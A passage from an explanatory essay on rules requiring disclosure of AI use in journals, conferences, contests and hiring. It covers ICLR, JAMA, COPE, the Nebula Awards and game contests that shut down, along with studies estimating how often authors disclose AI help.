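- developing theoretical models, and proposing or refining hypotheses
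- formulating mathematical claims, supplying critical ingredients of proofs, and writing proofs
- designing or commenting on methods and experiments, implementing methods, and interpreting results
- translation

Disclosure is recommended but not required for another 16 tasks, including editing for readability, searching for literature, making figures, drafting parts of the paper, brainstorming, and creating or editing code.

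Most of this follows the sensible idea that disclosure matters more the closer AI comes to the findings, but some of the boundaries are odd. "Implement methods" is on the required list and "create or edit software code" is on the recommended one, although machine learning researchers implement methods by writing code. The treatment of translation is stranger, because it puts the stricter duty on second-language writers, the group that Hosseini and colleagues wanted to protect from reviewers' prejudice. A researcher who writes a section in Korean and has a model translate it must disclose this, while a native English speaker who has a model draft the section from notes is only encouraged to.

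The 2027 policy warns of desk rejection for model-generated falsehoods, plagiarism and misrepresentation, but it specifies no penalty for a missing or incomplete AI-use section.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the AI-use sections of 160 randomly drawn submissions to the 2027 conference and sorted the papers by the most substantial use of AI in each. In 61 papers, AI had helped only with writing and similar tasks, such as literature search and figures. In 37 it had also helped with code, and in another 37 with ideas, analysis or interpretation. In 24 it had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. The remaining paper mentioned AI only as part of its method. None of the 160 reported using no AI.

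A mandatory section ensures that authors write something, but they still decide how much to reveal, and some of the statements were too vague to be much use. One group of authors wrote that they had AI "assist with writing this paper", which could mean anything from fixing commas to producing the whole text. Others disclosed "data generation" without saying which data, or "research development" without saying what that involved. Leysen and colleagues placed each vague statement at the lowest level it could mean, so the amount of AI research work is probably higher than they counted.

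### One simple rule or several levels

ICLR's 2026 rule illustrates what people dislike about blanket rules. It required disclosure whether AI had corrected a comma or designed an experiment, with the same possible sanction for failing to disclose either. Resnik and Hosseini have proposed requiring disclosure only when AI use is "intentional and substantial", and Nair reports that some journals have adopted this approach.

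The case for the blanket rule is that authors can follow it without interpreting anything. If only "substantial" use must be disclosed, authors have to judge what is substantial, and they have an interest in the answer. Under a blanket rule, anyone unsure whether restructuring an introduction counts as editing or drafting can simply disclose it. The Göttingen guide's mistake about *Nature* also suggests that exemptions are easily left out when rules are passed on to authors. And if nearly every paper has a statement, having one no longer sets an author apart, which should reduce the disclosure penalty for minor help.

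The drawback is that readers have to search many unimportant statements for the few that matter. Of the 160 sections that Leysen and colleagues read, 38% reported nothing beyond help with the text and similar tasks. A reviewer who keeps seeing such sections may well stop reading closely and miss the one reporting that an agent ran the experiments.

A disclosure rule may be able to distinguish between uses of AI and still be simple for authors. A submission form could ask everyone the same few questions (did AI write code, analyse data, propose the hypothesis, draft text?) and show reviewers only the answers that bear on the science. The conference would then decide whether a use crosses a threshold, so authors wouldn't have to. Elsevier and JMIR already ask every author about AI, and ICLR's task lists could supply the questions. The questions would have to be clearly worded, though, or authors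 would have as much trouble telling implementing a method from editing code on a form as they do under a policy.

### Uses that authors can't cure by disclosing them

Some rules bar a use of AI whether or not the author discloses it. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), an announcement from an American standards organisation for publishing and libraries, confirms that the August revision prohibits certain uses and explains why. RheumNow lists them. (Its author prepared the list with AI help, so anyone about to submit should consult the network's own table.) Authors may not use AI to:

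- generate or format references
- draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments
- write responses to reviewers and editors
- create or alter clinical images, illustrations, video or audio, unless this is part of the research methods and the authors disclose it

Authors may still make uniform changes to an image's brightness or contrast if they name the software and version and keep the original for inspection. Manusights' *JAMA AI Policy* (2026), a guide checked in October against the flagship journal's instructions, warns that each of the network's 13 journals publishes its own instructions.

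RheumNow links the first two prohibitions to editors receiving more manuscripts with plausible citations to papers that don't exist, and a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people without expertise in the topic. A disclosure rule would have done little about the letters, because an editor still has to read a letter that comes with an honest AI-use statement. Readers of an opinion piece want to know what an informed person thinks, so it loses much of its point if nobody held the opinion before a model wrote it. NeurIPS (2026) has a similar restriction for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Authors must substantially write these themselves and may use AI only for copy editing and similarly minor changes. The organisers call this a conservative choice and say they made it because AI-written papers put the peer review system at acute risk.

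The ban on formatting references with AI is harder to defend, because readers get the same list if the author checks each reference. But the ban has practical benefits. Standard reference managers, which the network recommends instead, don't invent papers, and an editor who finds an invented reference no longer has to ask whether the author disclosed using AI.

A ban also changes what an editor can learn from AI-use statements. In the earlier example, the author lost 5 points out of 100 by disclosing. If the journal forbids the use, an author who discloses it admits to a breach and could lose all 100, while the expected loss from staying silent is still 1 point. Authors who have broken the ban will therefore hardly ever say so. The ban can still deter people who read it before they start writing, but editors are unlikely to learn from the statements who ignored it.

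Research funders face the same choice. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has warned that it may reject proposals "substantially developed by AI", in Nair's words. It also prohibits reviewers from uploading applications to AI tools, because applications are confidential. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, has a similar restriction for reviewers but encourages applicants to disclose AI use in the project description. An applicant who used AI for a third of the background section could disclose that in an NSF proposal, but would have to guess whether NIH would consider it substantial.

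### When a published paper has undisclosed AI use

All these rules apply at submission. For published papers, most editors look to COPE, whose retraction guidelines have covered undisclosed AI use since September 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the passage, in which COPE recommends retraction for "any form of misrepresentation". COPE's examples are deception, fraud such as a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers), identity theft or fictitious authors, and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)".

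Nair concludes that failure to disclose is now a misrepresentation that can justify retracting a paper. The wording of COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) allows this reading, which would cover an author who forgot to mention help with grammar at a journal that asks for such help to be disclosed. But the guidelines also say that retraction is meant to correct the literature and alert readers to work so seriously flawed that they can't rely on its findings, "not to punish the authors". Undisclosed grammar help doesn't make a finding unreliable.

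Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* compares the possible responses. A correction is for small errors that leave the conclusions intact and involve no misconduct. A retraction requires clear evidence, for instance that findings are unreliable or misrepresented. An expression of concern, a published warning that a paper is in doubt, is for serious and credible worries that the editor can't yet resolve. Under these guidelines, the sensible course is to retract when undisclosed AI use misrepresents something readers rely on, such as where the data came from or who did the analysis, and otherwise to publish the missing disclosure as a correction. COPE doesn't make this distinction, so a stricter editor could also cite the guidelines to justify retracting in more cases.

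COPE's wording also treats failing to disclose AI use like making a false statement. That is fair if the author answered "no" to a direct question, but less fair if the journal only had a policy page that the author may never have opened.

In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains that editors judge whether a paper is credible, while the author's institution determines intent and blame. An editor who is confident that an article is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the institution to finish investigating, which gets bad papers out of the literature sooner. For the author, though, a notice that mentions misrepresentation will look much like a verdict of dishonesty, even if nobody has investigated whether they meant to deceive.

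COPE is not a regulator, and its new code of conduct for members has no separate provision on AI. Ridgway says this is because specific references could have been out of date by publication, and because journals differ in how open they are to AI. COPE's retraction guidelines still have wide influence, because ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* refers medical editors to them. ICMJE adds that after a fraudulent paper, editors can't assume that the same author's earlier work is valid. Editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for that work, or they may retract it. The sanction for proven fraud can therefore exceed the value of one paper, which is one of the conditions under which disclosure would be in an author's interest in the earlier example. However, the passage is about fraud, and a missing statement alone is much less serious.

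### Limits that don't depend on a statement

AI makes papers easy to produce, but they still take a lot of work to referee, as the site that published Kretschmer's essay points out in introducing its series on publishing. Honest disclosure can't solve this problem, so ICLR has also limited submissions for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that lacks a qualified reviewer among its authors, meaning someone who has published at a major conference or journal in the field. NIH similarly limited each lead researcher to six applications a year when it announced its rule on AI-written proposals.

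The higher limit affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit on newcomers' papers will probably matter more. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those had authors who had submitted several such papers. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of the papers without a qualified reviewer and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by people on its reviewing committee. (A quarter of a fifth of 19,525 submissions would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in the retrospective, so the figures must be loosely rounded or the two posts count differently.) The organisers acknowledge that some of these papers were excellent and that the limits will hurt some junior researchers with good work waiting and some established researchers from other fields.

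After making its decisions, ICLR also publishes the authors' names on every paper, including rejected ones. It has always done this, but the organisers consider it especially valuable now. They argue that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to have their names on it whatever the outcome. An author who submits careless AI-generated work therefore risks some damage to their reputation, even if nobody can prove how the work was made. The deterrent is weaker for newcomers, who have less reputation to lose.

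Unlike an AI-use statement, a limit on submissions is easy to check, because the organisers only have to count names. But the limit on newcomers gives people a new reason to misreport who did the work, because a group without a qualified reviewer can avoid the limit by adding an established researcher who contributed nothing. The organisers expect some of this "gift authorship" and ask anyone who learns of it to email them.

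## Rules for competitions and job applications

Contests and employers also receive more and more AI-made work. Unlike journals, they usually want to assess the person's ability, and many of their rules exist for that reason.

### Bans and disclosure rules in four contests

The Nebula Awards, a literary prize run by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), and the World Press Photo Contest for news photography ban AI-generated work. Two Australian school competitions allow AI but require students to disclose it: the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge, in which students program a game, and the Oliphant Science Awards, a science fair in South Australia. The table is based on the organisers' rules in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026), World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's *The challenge* and the Oliphant Science Awards'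 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*.

| Contest | AI use allowed | AI use barred | What organisers have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula Awards | Spellcheck, rules-based editing tools, database searches | Drafting or rewriting any of the text | The author's word |
| World Press Photo | Noise reduction, automatic adjustments and object selection, within limits | Generated images, generative fill, AI enlarging tools | Original camera files, forensic experts |
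| STEM Video Game Challenge | Small pieces of code, finding and fixing bugs | AI content that the team hasn't made its own | A design document, the source code, a screen recording |
| Oliphant Science Awards | "Appropriate" and transparent use | Entries that don't reflect the student's own thinking | A short written statement |

Contests turn to bans more readily than journals do because they rank the entrant's skill. The world has plenty of short stories, and a prize for one more is mainly a way to honour whoever wrote it. In SFWA's words, the Nebulas honour "writers and the work they create, not the LLMs they employ". (The few bans on AI writing at journals and conferences cover opinion pieces and position papers, where readers also care who is behind the text.)

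Disclosure rules, unlike bans, also leave contest judges to decide how many points to take off when AI wrote the code for a game. Reviewers don't have this problem, because they can check analysis code that AI wrote. The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's *AI AND TUTORIAL USE* tells judges that nobody has a good answer for how much to deduct, and advises them to look for evidence of learning.

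The Nebula Awards tried requiring disclosure for a few hours on 19 December 2025. SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025) excluded only works that a language model had written in full. Finalists who had used a model at any point in the writing had to disclose it, and the ballot would tell voters what they had used it for. SFWA's vice-president summed up much of the thinking behind that year's rule changes as "Trust the voters." According to Gizmodo, several authors and fans condemned the rule as only a partial stand against AI. Later the same day, SFWA's president announced in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) that works written even partly by a language model were ineligible. SFWA's board apologised three days later for its approach and wording.

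The amended rules still require finalists to disclose any use of a language model during the writing process, but SFWA now disqualifies those who disclose it. As with the bans at journals, authors who have knowingly broken the rule have little reason to say so. SFWA concedes that nobody can determine perfectly whether an author used a model, and says it supports authors' good-faith statements.

What authors have to disclose is also unclear. The rule covers use "at any point during the writing process", but SFWA's examples of disqualifying use, published in February 2026, all involve a model producing or changing text. A novelist who asked a chatbot how sailors reef a topsail and then wrote the scene alone has broken the rule as worded, but the examples don't include this kind of use. Such an author can ask the awards commissioner and appeal the answer to a rules committee and then to the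 board.

World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters* explains that the contest bans generated images because it doesn't want winning photographs to mislead the audience. A generated picture of a flood has no value as news, however much skill went into the prompt. AI enlarging tools break the rules for the same reason, since they add detail that the camera never recorded. Noise reduction is usually allowed because it doesn't add such detail.

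This ban is much easier to enforce than SFWA's because photographers whose entries reach the second-to-last round must hand over the original camera files. The contest has required this since 2014, long before image generators were any good. If the forensic experts have questions, the photographer gets 24 hours to answer. The contest also requires disclosure of staging, so a portrait photographer who tells the subject where to stand must mention it in the caption. This division seems sensible, because a posed portrait is still a record of a real person once viewers know it is posed.

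None of the four contests has a separate category for AI work. World Press Photo came closest in 2023, when it announced that it would welcome AI-generated entries. RightsTech's *The World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI images* (2023) reports that photojournalists objected at once, and the foundation barred such images from its Open Format category. A separate category would be a compromise, but it would depend on entrants classifying their work truthfully, and a work that is half human and half AI wouldn't clearly belong in either category.

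The science fair requires the least disclosure. For a board game, the Oliphant Science Awards' *Games Project Checklist* requires a written statement of around 100 words that explains the scientific principle, describes how the student made the game and with what help, and acknowledges any AI tools. That leaves room for perhaps a sentence about AI. The checklist does place AI alongside help from parents, which science fairs have always had to worry about.

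### Two contests that gave up

In November 2026, the organisers of two game-making contests announced that they could no longer run them because of AI-made entries. The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge had a disclosure rule. The organisers of the Atari Homebrew Awards, which are for new amateur games that run on old Atari machines, apparently had no AI rule and couldn't find one that worked.

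The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) ran the STEM challenge, a video game development competition for students in Years 3 to 12, for 12 years. Students entered alone or in teams of up to four, and Teacher magazine's *Students excel in video game development* reported 354 games in 2025. On 10 November, PC Gamer's *Educational game dev program cancelled* reported that the 2026 contest would be the last. ACER's Cathy Zemaitis said that generative AI had made it "harder to judge what students made themselves" and had moved the programme away from its purpose (Parrish, 2026, *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop*).

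The contest allowed AI if a team "carefully referenced" it in the design document submitted with the game, though the headlines could give the impression that students had ignored a ban. Teams had to say exactly what they had used AI for, add screenshots where possible, and explain how and why they had changed its output, which is more than most journals ask for.

The weak point was checking compliance. Judges were volunteers, and any school that entered a team had to supply at least one. Under the guidance, judges who suspected inappropriate AI use were to look in the design document for sudden changes in style and for personal reflections, though a chatbot can write those too. Neither the design document nor the source code reliably showed who had written the code. This mattered because students could include a small piece of AI code within their own but could not submit a game written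 entirely by AI.

A team that hid its AI use also had little to lose. ACER could disqualify anyone who broke the Australian STEM Video Game Challenge's official rules, but those rules don't mention AI. The guidance was that judges should give students the benefit of the doubt, and its suggested response to a suspicious entry was a friendly comment that the document seemed to lack the team's own thoughts. In the earlier inequality, both the chance of discovery and the sanction were close to zero, so honesty was the only reason to disclose. ACER could hardly have made the sanction much harsher, because some entrants were eight or nine years old.

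ACER could have made discovery more likely. Only 30 entries reached the final (five in each of four categories and ten in the oldest age group), and a judge could have called each team and asked it to change something in its game. But Zemaitis confirmed that ACER would not adapt the rules, according to Ernicke in *Zu viel KI*. Calls to the finalists would have protected the prizes, though a student with a generated game could still have taken an honest student's place in the final. The calls would also have done little for the contest's other purpose, teaching children to make games, because students who generate their games miss out on that whether or not they reach the final.

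Some of the students who lost out had done the work themselves. Parrish quotes a parent whose son and his friends had met regularly for several years to build their entries.

The host of the Atari Homebrew Awards, who goes by James and ZeroPage Homebrew, called off the ninth edition on 23 November. *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (McFerran, 2026) quotes the host's explanation that language models can now create full games without the developer writing any code. Some developers were releasing several games a week.

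James wanted to reward only people who coded their own games. Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* sets out the three rules that the host considered:

- **Exclude any game with AI involvement.** This would have shut out talented programmers who had perhaps used AI only for a repetitive job such as entering data. By James's account, the great majority of developers now use AI to some degree.
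- **Admit everything.** Games that AI had made in a few days would have competed with games that people had coded by hand over many months, and the people would have had good reason to complain.
- **Set a limit on how much AI a game may contain.** There is "no standard of reporting or calculating how much AI was used", as James puts it in GamesRadar+'s *Flood of new AI games" kills retro homebrew competition*.

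The third option also depended on developers disclosing their AI use. Tagliaferri reports in *Gli Atari Homebrew Awards sono stati sospesi* that some were very open, some admitted to AI use only in general terms, and others didn't answer at all. Rétrologie adds that some still refused after James had asked several times.

The way the awards find their candidates made this worse. The organisers consider every eligible game released during the year rather than taking entries (ZeroPage Homebrew, 2023, *Atari Homebrew Awards History + FAQ*). There was therefore no entry form on which to ask about AI use, and a developer who ignored James's messages had broken no rule. A form with a compulsory AI-use statement would have let the organisers leave out games whose makers wouldn't answer, though it would not have stopped anyone from lying.

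The awards had usually dealt with unequal competition by splitting categories. They separated original games from ports of existing ones, because nostalgia could sway voters, and created a category for games of up to four kilobytes. Anyone can check a game's size, but an AI category would have required developers to reveal whether they had used AI, which they were withholding.

ACER has ended its contest permanently, but James has only suspended the Atari awards and hopes to bring them back once things settle. The Nebula Awards rely just as heavily on entrants' honesty and are still running. They are probably safer for now because they ask only a short list of finalists about AI use, and most of those finalists have a reputation to lose.

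### What employers ask

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees employment in Australia's federal government, published one of the more detailed guides for employers in April 2026. Its *Guide for managing candidate use of AI in Recruitment* does not make disclosure a general requirement. All agencies must give candidates a set of principles on AI use, and should make clear which stages call for unaided work. The Commission suggests a disclosure question for agencies that want to assess how well a candidate uses AI, a skill it expects most government jobs to need.

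The sample question opens with an assurance that the agency supports AI use in applications, followed by "Has AI been used in the preparation of any part of your application?" Candidates who tick "yes" briefly describe the tools and say which parts the tools helped with. Candidates who tick "no" learn from an optional note that they will get another chance to show their AI skills later, which is meant to keep a truthful "no" from counting against them too.

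The Commission tells recruiters that disclosed AI use "shouldn't be viewed as a negative", but failing to disclose it when asked counts as inappropriate use, as does misrepresenting one's work. The agency should then pause the application, explain the concern to the candidate and let them respond. If the candidate gave false or misleading information, the agency should remove them from the process, and existing public servants may also face sanctions under their code of conduct. If the matter is discovered only after the person has started work, it goes to the agency's conduct team.

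The right to respond matters because the threshold is low. The question covers writing assistants and résumé builders as well as chatbots. Someone who filled in a template on a job site may not know it used AI, and would answer "no" in good faith.

*Guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in candidate applications* (2025), from NHS Employers, goes less far. NHS Employers, which advises health service organisations in England on staffing, suggests that employers could state that they monitor AI use and that applicants must declare it, including the tools and the purpose, or could put a yes/no question before the application form. It advises against automatically rejecting people who declare AI use or seem to have used it. An employer who still thinks such an applicant is suitable should talk to them and check that they understand the subject. One reason it gives is that applicants from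 traditionally disadvantaged groups are more likely to use AI, so intolerance of AI could exclude them.

The same guidance suggests telling candidates that relying too much on AI may reduce their chances. An applicant who reads that warning next to a question about AI use could reasonably conclude that answering "no" gives them a better chance.

Some companies set a different rule for each stage of hiring. The *AI Usage Policy for Hiring* (2026) of Two Chairs, an American mental health company, lets applicants use AI on the format and wording of a résumé as long as the content is true. It bans generative AI in live interviews and allows it in take-home assignments only if the hiring manager agrees in advance. It disqualifies anyone who uses AI in other ways, but exempts assistive technology for people with disabilities.

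Setting different AI rules for each stage of hiring makes sense because each stage measures something different. A résumé mostly lists facts, so it matters little whether AI helped with the wording. An interview is supposed to show how the applicant thinks, and it can't do that if the applicant reads out a chatbot's answers.

The AI company Anthropic started with a ban and later came to a similar arrangement. In early 2025 its application form asked people not to use AI assistants at any point in the process and to answer "Yes" to confirm that they had read this and agreed. ITPro's *‘Please do not use AI assistants during the application process’* reproduces the wording from a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic wanted to understand applicants' personal interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well they communicate unaided. A company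 can want employees who use AI well and can also explain themselves without it, though the request looked odd to many people because Anthropic encouraged its staff to use AI.

In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the request with guidance for each stage of hiring. Applicants could now use its chatbot, Claude, to refine a draft they had written themselves. They were still expected not to use AI in live interviews, or in take-home tests unless the instructions allowed it.

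### What AI does to a cover letter

AI use can make a written application less informative, which gives employers a practical reason to care about it. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues measured this in a spring 2024 field experiment, reported in *Labor Market Signals*. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities each write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group received a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts and could use ChatGPT, which the researchers blocked for everyone else. Two recruiters from the company then rated each letter without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

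Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of the letters by just over 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average letter to about the 59th percentile. Weaker applicants gained the most, so the letters became more alike and less useful for telling strong applicants from weak ones. But recruiters were no more inclined to interview the ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had mainly improved the openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about the part where applicants explain why they want the job. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with that part, but it helped them little.

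The study is small, and its figures are less certain than they look. In a version from March 2025, Abbas Nejad and colleagues report a gain of 0.222 with a standard error of 0.117, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 0.45. The interview result is even less certain, since the odds of a high rating could have more than halved or more than doubled. Those ratings also measured how likely recruiters were to invite someone, not actual invitations. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far behind today's models, so newer models may improve the personal section even though GPT-3.5 did not.

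The researchers also modeled how much worse employers match people to jobs when applicants use AI. The March 2025 version put the loss in efficiency at up to 6%, and a later version put it at up to 0.8%. The estimate shrank so much between drafts that it probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright tested more directly whether evaluators can still tell who is skilled. According to Columbia Business School's summary, more than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs each produced four application texts or pitches, two in their own field and two outside it. They wrote one of each pair with ChatGPT and one without. Over 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, read eight texts each. AI improved the texts overall but made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling experts from non-experts. It also made evaluators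 more likely to want further information, such as references.

That average combines two opposite effects. In English-speaking countries, AI mostly helped less skilled people sound like experts. Where English was not the main language, it mostly helped experts express what they knew, and evaluators became better at recognising those experts. An employer who marks down every AI-assisted letter would therefore lose useful information about some foreign applicants.

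Galdin and Silbert studied tens of thousands of applications on the job site Freelancer.com. According to Ebanks's CNN report, *AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable*, cover letters became longer and better written after ChatGPT appeared, and employers gave them less weight. Ebanks also reports that the hiring rate and the average starting wage fell. This claim needs some caution because Silbert describes the result as what might happen "if we do nothing" to improve the flow of information, which sounds more like a projection than a count of lost jobs.

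These results measure what AI use does to applications, not what happens when candidates disclose it, although the Dutch team ran a second experiment in which some recruiters learned who had used AI. The results do show why an employer might want to ask. Recruiters in the Dutch study did no better than chance at telling which letters had AI help. That should worry anyone who relies on NHS Employers' list of warning signs, which includes stilted language and too many semicolons. The leading detectors would do much better than recruiters or the list, but NHS Employers advised against unproven tools and thought that no recognised detector existed.

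An employer can also stop relying on the letter. NHS Employers suggests replacing the general supporting statement with job-specific questions, and the Australian Public Service Commission suggests two or three targeted questions instead of a pitch of 500 to 700 words. Such questions probably hinder AI use less than they did in 2025, because a current model can tailor an answer to a job description and a résumé in seconds. But they still give an interviewer specific answers to follow up on.

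### Whether the question is a trap

Asking job applicants whether they used AI can punish honesty. Suppose 100 equally good people apply for 20 interview places, and 60 of them used AI on the application. If the employer doesn't ask about AI, everyone has a 20% chance of an interview. If the employer asks, half of the AI users say yes, and the panel quietly rejects them, the other 70 applicants each have a 29% chance. Those 70 include the 30 AI users who lied, so they benefit from the question, while the 30 who told the truth have no chance. In this case, an employer who wanted to hire truthful people would have done better not to ask.

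The usual reply is that the answer is only meant to start a conversation. Both public bodies recommend one, and a candidate who used AI for the wording but knows the job should do well in it. But if only candidates who said "yes" face this extra check, and nerves or bad luck make one good candidate in ten fail it, saying "yes" lowers a good candidate's chance from 20% to 18%. That is a much smaller penalty than rejection, but candidates can still avoid it by lying.

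The reply works if everyone on the shortlist gets the same follow-up, whatever they answered. A good candidate then loses nothing by disclosing, and even a small chance of discovery makes honesty the better choice. The Commission's guide comes close to this by telling agencies to check candidates' claims in general through interviews and referees, with questions such as what the person individually contributed to a project. It is fair to ask this even of someone who wrote every word alone, and a candidate whose chatbot made up the project would find it awkward to answer.

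However, the guide's instruction not to view AI use as a negative may not stop panel members from marking down applicants who ticked the box, which would be the disclosure penalty again. It would be safer for the personnel office to keep the answers until the panel has drawn up its shortlist, much as Hosseini and colleagues would hide language help from reviewers. The panel could still discuss AI use at the interview, which is when the Commission wants it to come up. If the job requires AI skills, though, the panel needs the answers earlier.

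Two Chairs times its disclosure rule better, at least for take-home work. Candidates must ask the hiring manager for permission to use AI before they start, so they have no earlier use to admit. If the manager says no, they can still do the assignment without AI, though the manager will know they wanted to use it.

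## How often people disclose, and the reasons they give for silence

The evidence on how often people disclose AI use comes almost entirely from research papers. Job applications are private, so outsiders can't count the statements in them. Journals either print authors' statements or keep them in a submission system where staff can count them. The share of papers with a statement ranges from 0.1% to practically all.

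### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

The lowest count of disclosures comes from He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which the journal PNAS published in 2026. In January 2025 they collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all ranked in the top quarter of their subject in a standard citation index. Of these, 3,556 (about 70%) required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. They then used the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 to estimate how much AI-written text had appeared in these journals.

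Their method relies on the fact that language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "intricate" appears in 1% of the abstracts people write and in 11% of those a language model writes. If 3% of this year's abstracts contain the word, and *a* is the share that a model wrote, then

0.01 × (1 − a) + 0.11 × a = 0.03

which gives a = 20%. He and Bu did this with all adjectives at once and chose the share of AI text that made the observed frequencies most likely. Liang et al. (2025), who developed the method, estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers but no more than 9% of mathematics papers.

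Such an estimate applies to a large group of papers and can't identify which of them are AI-written. In the example, people wrote 27% of the abstracts that contain "intricate", and 89% of the AI-written abstracts don't contain it. Word frequencies also can't show whether a model polished a text or drafted it. He and Bu acknowledge this, and add that the formulaic style of some technical fields, or the habits of second-language writers, may look like AI writing.

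AI text increased about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. He and Bu conclude that policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but most of these policies allow AI as long as authors report using it, so there was little reason to expect less use. The comparison is also weak because He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and a rule from late 2024 could hardly have affected a paper from 2023. Nearly 800 more journals had begun to require disclosure by October 2025, and some of the rules in the January collection may have been just as new when they were collected.

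He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for mentions of AI tools, then used a language model to pick out passages in which authors disclosed help with writing. They found disclosures in 76 papers, or 0.1%. In early 2023 the rate was only 0.01%. By the first quarter of 2025 it had reached 0.43%, and there was about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use.

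The one-in-40 ratio implies that AI accounted for about 17% of the text in that quarter (40 × 0.43%), but that is an estimate for all the papers pooled together. If many authors each had AI rewrite a few sentences, far more than 17% of papers would contain some AI text. Other flaws make disclosure look rarer than it was. He and Bu say their count covered the methods and acknowledgments, so it may have missed statements in a separate section before the references, where Elsevier asks authors to put them. It also leaves out AI help with code or data. And some authors who disclosed nothing did not have to, because their journal had no rule or exempted copy editing. One in 40 is therefore a poor estimate of the compliance rate, which is probably higher.

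Disclosure was not significantly more common in journals with a disclosure rule, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). With only 76 disclosures to compare, a moderate effect would have been easy to miss.

### Medical journals that ask every author

Publishers can count disclosures more reliably than outsiders can, because they have the answers authors gave at submission. BMJ Group has asked every submitting author about AI use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 25,114 research papers submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November of that year. Of these, 1,431 (5.7%) disclosed any AI use. Among the papers that did, 87% reported help with writing and 7.5% reported translation. Fifteen disclosed that AI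 had written code.

Surveys from around that time put the share of researchers who use AI far higher, at 28% to 76%, according to the summary of the final version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026). Those surveys covered AI use in general, and someone who uses a chatbot every week may still write a particular paper without it. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

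Authors disclosed AI use in about 7% of submissions from Europe and about 2% of those from Oceania. These rates are calculated from the BMJ abstract, which gives them as 31.0% and 1.0%. The abstract's figures must be each region's share of all disclosures, since 31% of Europe's 6,523 submissions would be more than the total number of disclosures. The odds ratios in the same abstract fit this reading, and suggest that South America had the highest rate, at roughly 9%. Most researchers in Oceania work in English, so they may have less need of AI and less to disclose.

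The JAMA Network has asked authors a similar question since August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found disclosures in 2.7% of 82,829 submissions to the network's 13 journals up to May 2025. In the team's final count, which runs to October 2025, authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 submissions, according to a MedPage Today report copied in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The rate rose from 1.71% at the start to 5.97% at the end. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that editors "simply have to trust authors to be honest".

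To estimate how many authors used AI, Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) between 2021 and 2024. It flagged only 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT, or 0.22%, so false positives were rare. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections. If authors at BMJ journals used AI to the same extent that year, no more than about a quarter of them disclosed it (5.7% divided by 23%). This estimate is rough because the two publishers attract different authors and the detector doesn't distinguish translation or editing from full generation.

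Unlike He and Bu, Evanko and Di Natale knew when the rule they studied was introduced. In late 2023 the AACR journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. The number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34 in that quarter, then started to rise again. (The abstract reports a drop of more than 50%, but these numbers give 26%.) Even an outright ban had only a brief effect where compliance was hard to check.

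At the JAMA Network, authors disclosed AI use more often in papers that were rejected or withdrawn before review than in papers that editors accepted or sent back for revision. There was a similar pattern at the AACR journals when AI use was identified by a detector instead of by disclosure. Papers with detected AI text were much more likely to be rejected before review, wherever the authors worked. So AI use may be more common in weaker papers, and the JAMA figures don't establish whether disclosing it also hurt a paper's chances.

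Disclosures made at submission don't always reach a journal's readers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open, one of the 13 journals, published between January 2022 and March 2025. Only 15 (0.2%) acknowledged that a language model had helped with the writing. Perlis and colleagues found that 4.1% of submissions to the same journal disclosed AI use.

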